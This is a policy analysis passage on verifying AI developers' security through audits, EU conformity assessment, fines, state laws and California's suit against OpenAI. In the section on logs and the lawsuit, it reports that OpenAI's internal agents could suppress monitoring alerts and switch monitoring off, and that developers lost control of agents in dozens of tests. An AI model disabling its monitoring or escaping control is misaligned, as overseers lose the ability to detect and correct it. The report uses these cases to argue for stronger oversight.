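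A government inspector could do all this without an invitation, and could also test whether the controls work. After telling only the security chief, the inspector might try to copy a dummy file the size of the weights out of the network. If nobody notices, the developer has a security problem that would not show up even in a perfect list of approvals.

| | Self-declaration | Third-party audit | Government inspection |
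|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only the developer's staff use them | Auditor tests through an API, or on the developer's machines to look for backdoors or try retraining | The same, but the law can require the developer to cooperate |
| Logs | Staff check their own | Auditor chooses what to examine | Inspector can demand complete records and order the developer to keep them |
| Staff | Managers ask colleagues | Private interviews, if the contract allows them | Private interviews, and sworn testimony where the law provides for it |
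| Main weakness | Nobody outside checks | The developer usually pays the auditor | Inspectors are scarce, and their files attract spies |

It is important for the auditor to work on the developer's machines because any copy of the weights sent elsewhere could be stolen. But the auditor then depends on the developer's equipment, and should compare hashes to check that the weights being tested are the ones in service.

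Logs are less reliable evidence than they used to be. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its internal AI agents could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, according to California's attorney general, cited in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A standard should therefore require developers to send security logs to a system that neither their ordinary staff nor their agents can change.

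### Conformity assessment in the EU

Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the system meets the AI Act, and add the CE mark. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the provider does the assessment itself, so a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system needs no outside review. The provider checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation.

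The rule is stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people in a crowd. A notified body, an assessment organisation designated by an EU country, must assess the system unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards. The notified body reviews the documentation and can run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for the trained model, including the weights, only after other reasonable methods have failed to establish whether the system complies.

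A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements the standard covers. An authority can still find the system non-compliant, but it must show why following the standard was not enough. A bank assessing its own credit-scoring system avoids having to argue about what "appropriate" cyber security means. A biometric provider benefits more, because the presumption can also remove the need for an outside assessor. As Europe completes its standards, outside assessors may therefore examine fewer biometric systems before sale.

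AI in regulated products follows the procedures of the older product laws. It counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires an outside assessment, and legislators wrote most of those laws with physical dangers in mind. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, July 2026) argues that the resulting classification does not properly account for risks specific to AI. The paper also questions whether several of the procedures are suitable for assessing AI systems. A procedure that works for a machine with a fixed design may not work for a model that the provider retrains every month.

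Jacobs and three colleagues point out that the choice of procedure also affects what assessors have to prove. In each EU country, a notifying authority designates the notified bodies and can rely on the national accreditation body to check that they are competent and independent. An organisation may know how to audit quality management but not how to test a language model by attacking it. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which would have more work if more systems needed accredited assessors, but their criticism concerns the Act's structure and anyone can check it against the text.

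A notified body's certificate for an Annex III system can last up to four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications.

Conforming to ETSI's baseline standard, EN 304 223, does not give a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. According to WiredGov, ETSI was still developing TS 104 216, the companion document on conformity assessment, in January 2026. Without an agreed method, one assessor might accept a written policy as proof of secure development while another asks to see the build servers. Customers told that a model conforms to EN 304 223 should therefore ask who assessed it and what evidence they examined.

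### European powers and fines

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models directly. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or by other means, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

National authorities will enforce the rules for high-risk systems once those rules apply. For a bank's credit scoring, the authority will normally be the financial supervisor, which already knows the bank. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's main duties is again 3 per cent or €15 million. For giving an authority misleading information, it is 1 per cent or €7.5 million. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

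The size of a fine matters less if violations are rarely detected. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could save €20 million by leaving out a security measure. The maximum fine would be €300 million, but if the chance of having to pay it is 5 per cent, the expected cost is only €15 million and breaking the rule is profitable. Doubling the chance to 10 per cent raises the expected cost to €30 million. Doubling the maximum fine would have the same effect in theory, but regulators seldom impose the maximum, so hiring more inspectors is probably the better investment.

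### State laws and the federal probe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10^26 operations must publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

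The law's definition of an incident leaves a large security gap. It covers theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer whose best model was stolen would not have to report the theft on that ground alone. The stolen copy might spread to hundreds of computers before anyone was hurt.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) expects the way California implements the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law but requires faster incident reporting, within 72 hours. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws mainly make developers keep their own promises. A developer that follows a weak framework is in a better legal position than one that fails to follow an ambitious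 framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

The Federal Trade Commission relies on its older power over unfair and deceptive business practices. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. It can act against a company that misleads customers about its security, but it must first establish what the company promised.

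### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the company misled the public about its safety practices and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

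The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but admitted more than 80 to investigators. The gap may partly reflect different ideas of what is worth publishing. But the higher figure came out only after the state opened an investigation and served a subpoena, which no customer or private auditor can do.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since the break-in, and to its stronger safeguards. If other developers have the same problem, that supports a common standard, but it does not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own practices.

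The state wants up to $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication instead, and a million of those would raise the maximum to $5 billion. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged practices and change how it works. The order to change would probably affect security most, since OpenAI would have to obey it or face further penalties.

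A recognised standard for isolating dangerous tests would have made the case simpler for both sides. Without one, Bonta has to persuade a court that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and OpenAI has no certificate to cite in its defence. The court may set requirements for a technical field it has little experience in, based on evidence from one incident.

### Hazard levels and resident examiners

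*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, would bring inspectors in much earlier. Several US agencies and national laboratories would sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and each would have required safeguards. The agencies would have six months to publish them.

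Six months is very little time, given that Europe's standards bodies missed a deadline of almost two years for a comparable job. The comparison with nuclear material is also imperfect. An inspector can weigh plutonium, but a model's measured ability depends on the testers' skill and can rise after release if someone finds a better way to use the model. An agency would have to move models between levels as testing improved.

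Federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models, with full access to premises and models during development. The proposal copies this from the supervision of large banks and nuclear plants, and limits the examiners to national security matters. A resident examiner would see a new test environment before anyone used it, and might have asked why the one in July could reach the internet. Examiners who spend years beside the same engineers may come to share their views. America's nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant for this reason, and an AI regulator could do the same.

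The proposal's liability section covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so a bank that lost money through a commercial model would gain no new legal claim. Contractors would have to test their systems independently and disclose known risks and serious incidents. They could be liable for harm if they knowingly hid a risk, recklessly ignored warnings or misrepresented what a system could do. According to the proposal, legal protections for makers of conventional weapons can now shield AI companies too.

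*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stricter state laws.

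Britain is further behind on legal powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including no legal right of access to models, no independent checks on safety claims and no power to stop a dangerous system.

### Too few assessors

The most immediate objection is that too few people are qualified to do the checking. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting in June on a proposed federal framework, listed certified assessors among the things that "do not yet exist" and expected them to take several years to develop. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has nevertheless given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Developers can probably hire auditors by then, but nobody has settled what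 those auditors should be qualified to do.

The severity of the assessor shortage depends on how many systems need assessment. A team that takes four weeks over a full assessment can do at most 13 a year. Assessing ten leading developers quarterly would mean 40 assessments a year, which would need four teams. Assessing a thousand high-risk systems quarterly would need about 308 teams. A standard could therefore require expert assessment of the most capable models now, and rely on self-declaration with random checks for the rest until more assessors are trained.

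The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation takes a similar view in its August framework (ARI, 2026), which would start with government examiners. Accredited private assessors would help only once their market was strong enough that they didn't depend on pleasing the companies they check. This would avoid a rush of new firms selling easy certificates. But governments would be recruiting from the same small group of experts as the developers, who pay far more, so they would need to offer unusually high salaries or borrow staff from national laboratories.

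### Queues

Delays can arise even when there are enough assessors. NIST validates cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data for federal agencies. Accredited private laboratories test the modules, but government staff review every report before NIST issues a certificate. Reports piled up at the review stage, so more laboratories would not have helped much. Vendors have often waited more than a year, and in 2024 NIST began to issue interim certificates to reduce the backlog.

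Each certificate covers one version of an encryption module, so a vendor that repairs a flaw may have to offer customers a choice between the flawed, certified version and a repaired, uncertified one. The same rule would cause more trouble in an AI standard, because developers change models far more often than vendors change encryption modules.

When the queue for FedRAMP authorisation grew too long, some federal agencies used cloud services without it, Mitch and colleagues report. A review that customers bypass gives less security than a simpler check they would have accepted. To reduce delays, regulators can issue temporary certificates that tightly limit what the system may do, let urgent fixes go live before review, and use the kind of automated evidence that ETSI describes in TS 104 008. They should also publish waiting times so that everyone can see when the scheme needs more staff.

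### The cost to small companies

Security rules cost small companies a larger share of their turnover, because an audit is not much cheaper for a small company than for a large one. If an audit costs €200,000 (an invented figure), a developer with a turnover of €1 billion spends 0.02 per cent of it, and one with a turnover of €2 million spends 10 per cent. Many American businesses with fewer than 50 employees report that the rules for defence contractors keep them out of the market, and Mitch and colleagues found that some had given up defence work.

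The usual reply is to match the rules to the risk. FedRAMP has three levels of requirement, and the government offers small defence contractors free advice and training. In AI, the developers of the most dangerous models also tend to be the richest, so strict rules for them would not affect most small companies. This approach fails when a small company downloads a powerful open-weight model and adapts it, because the model's risk is then out of proportion to the company's budget. The original developer could help by publishing signed test results and ready-made tests, so the small company only has to examine what it changed.

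### Compliance on paper

A company can meet a standard on paper and still be easy to attack. One security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under detailed rules may meet each requirement and assume they are safe. Templates make this easier. METR (2025), for example, published a template safety framework that a developer could fill in, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on California's law. METR doesn't believe that the template reduces risks to acceptable levels.

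Paperwork still has some value, because a written commitment lets a regulator catch a company that breaks it, as California is now trying to do. A standard can also make evidence harder to fake by requiring the results of attacks instead of descriptions of defences, and by having the assessor choose which systems and weeks of logs to examine. Assessors need testing too. A regulator could give several of them the same deliberately flawed system and withdraw accreditation from any that pass it. The payment card industry might have found its weak scanners this way before they issued certificates.

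### Developers in other countries

A regulator has little power over a developer with no office, staff or money in its territory. The AI Act formally applies to any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and most foreign providers of general-purpose models must appoint a representative in the EU. But fines are harder to collect from a foreign company that ignores them. Regulators can block access to a hosted service, but they can't stop people from using a model they have already downloaded.

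The regulator can act on users instead. A European bank needs a licence to operate, so its supervisor can forbid it to use a model that comes without test results, a signature or a record of its origin, wherever the developer is based. Government purchasing rules work the same way, and RAND's second option would apply to any foreign developer that wanted to sell to the US federal government. Large buyers acting together could make a standard hard for commercial developers to ignore, but they would have no influence over a criminal who runs an open-weight model at home, or over a developer that gives its models away and does not need their business.
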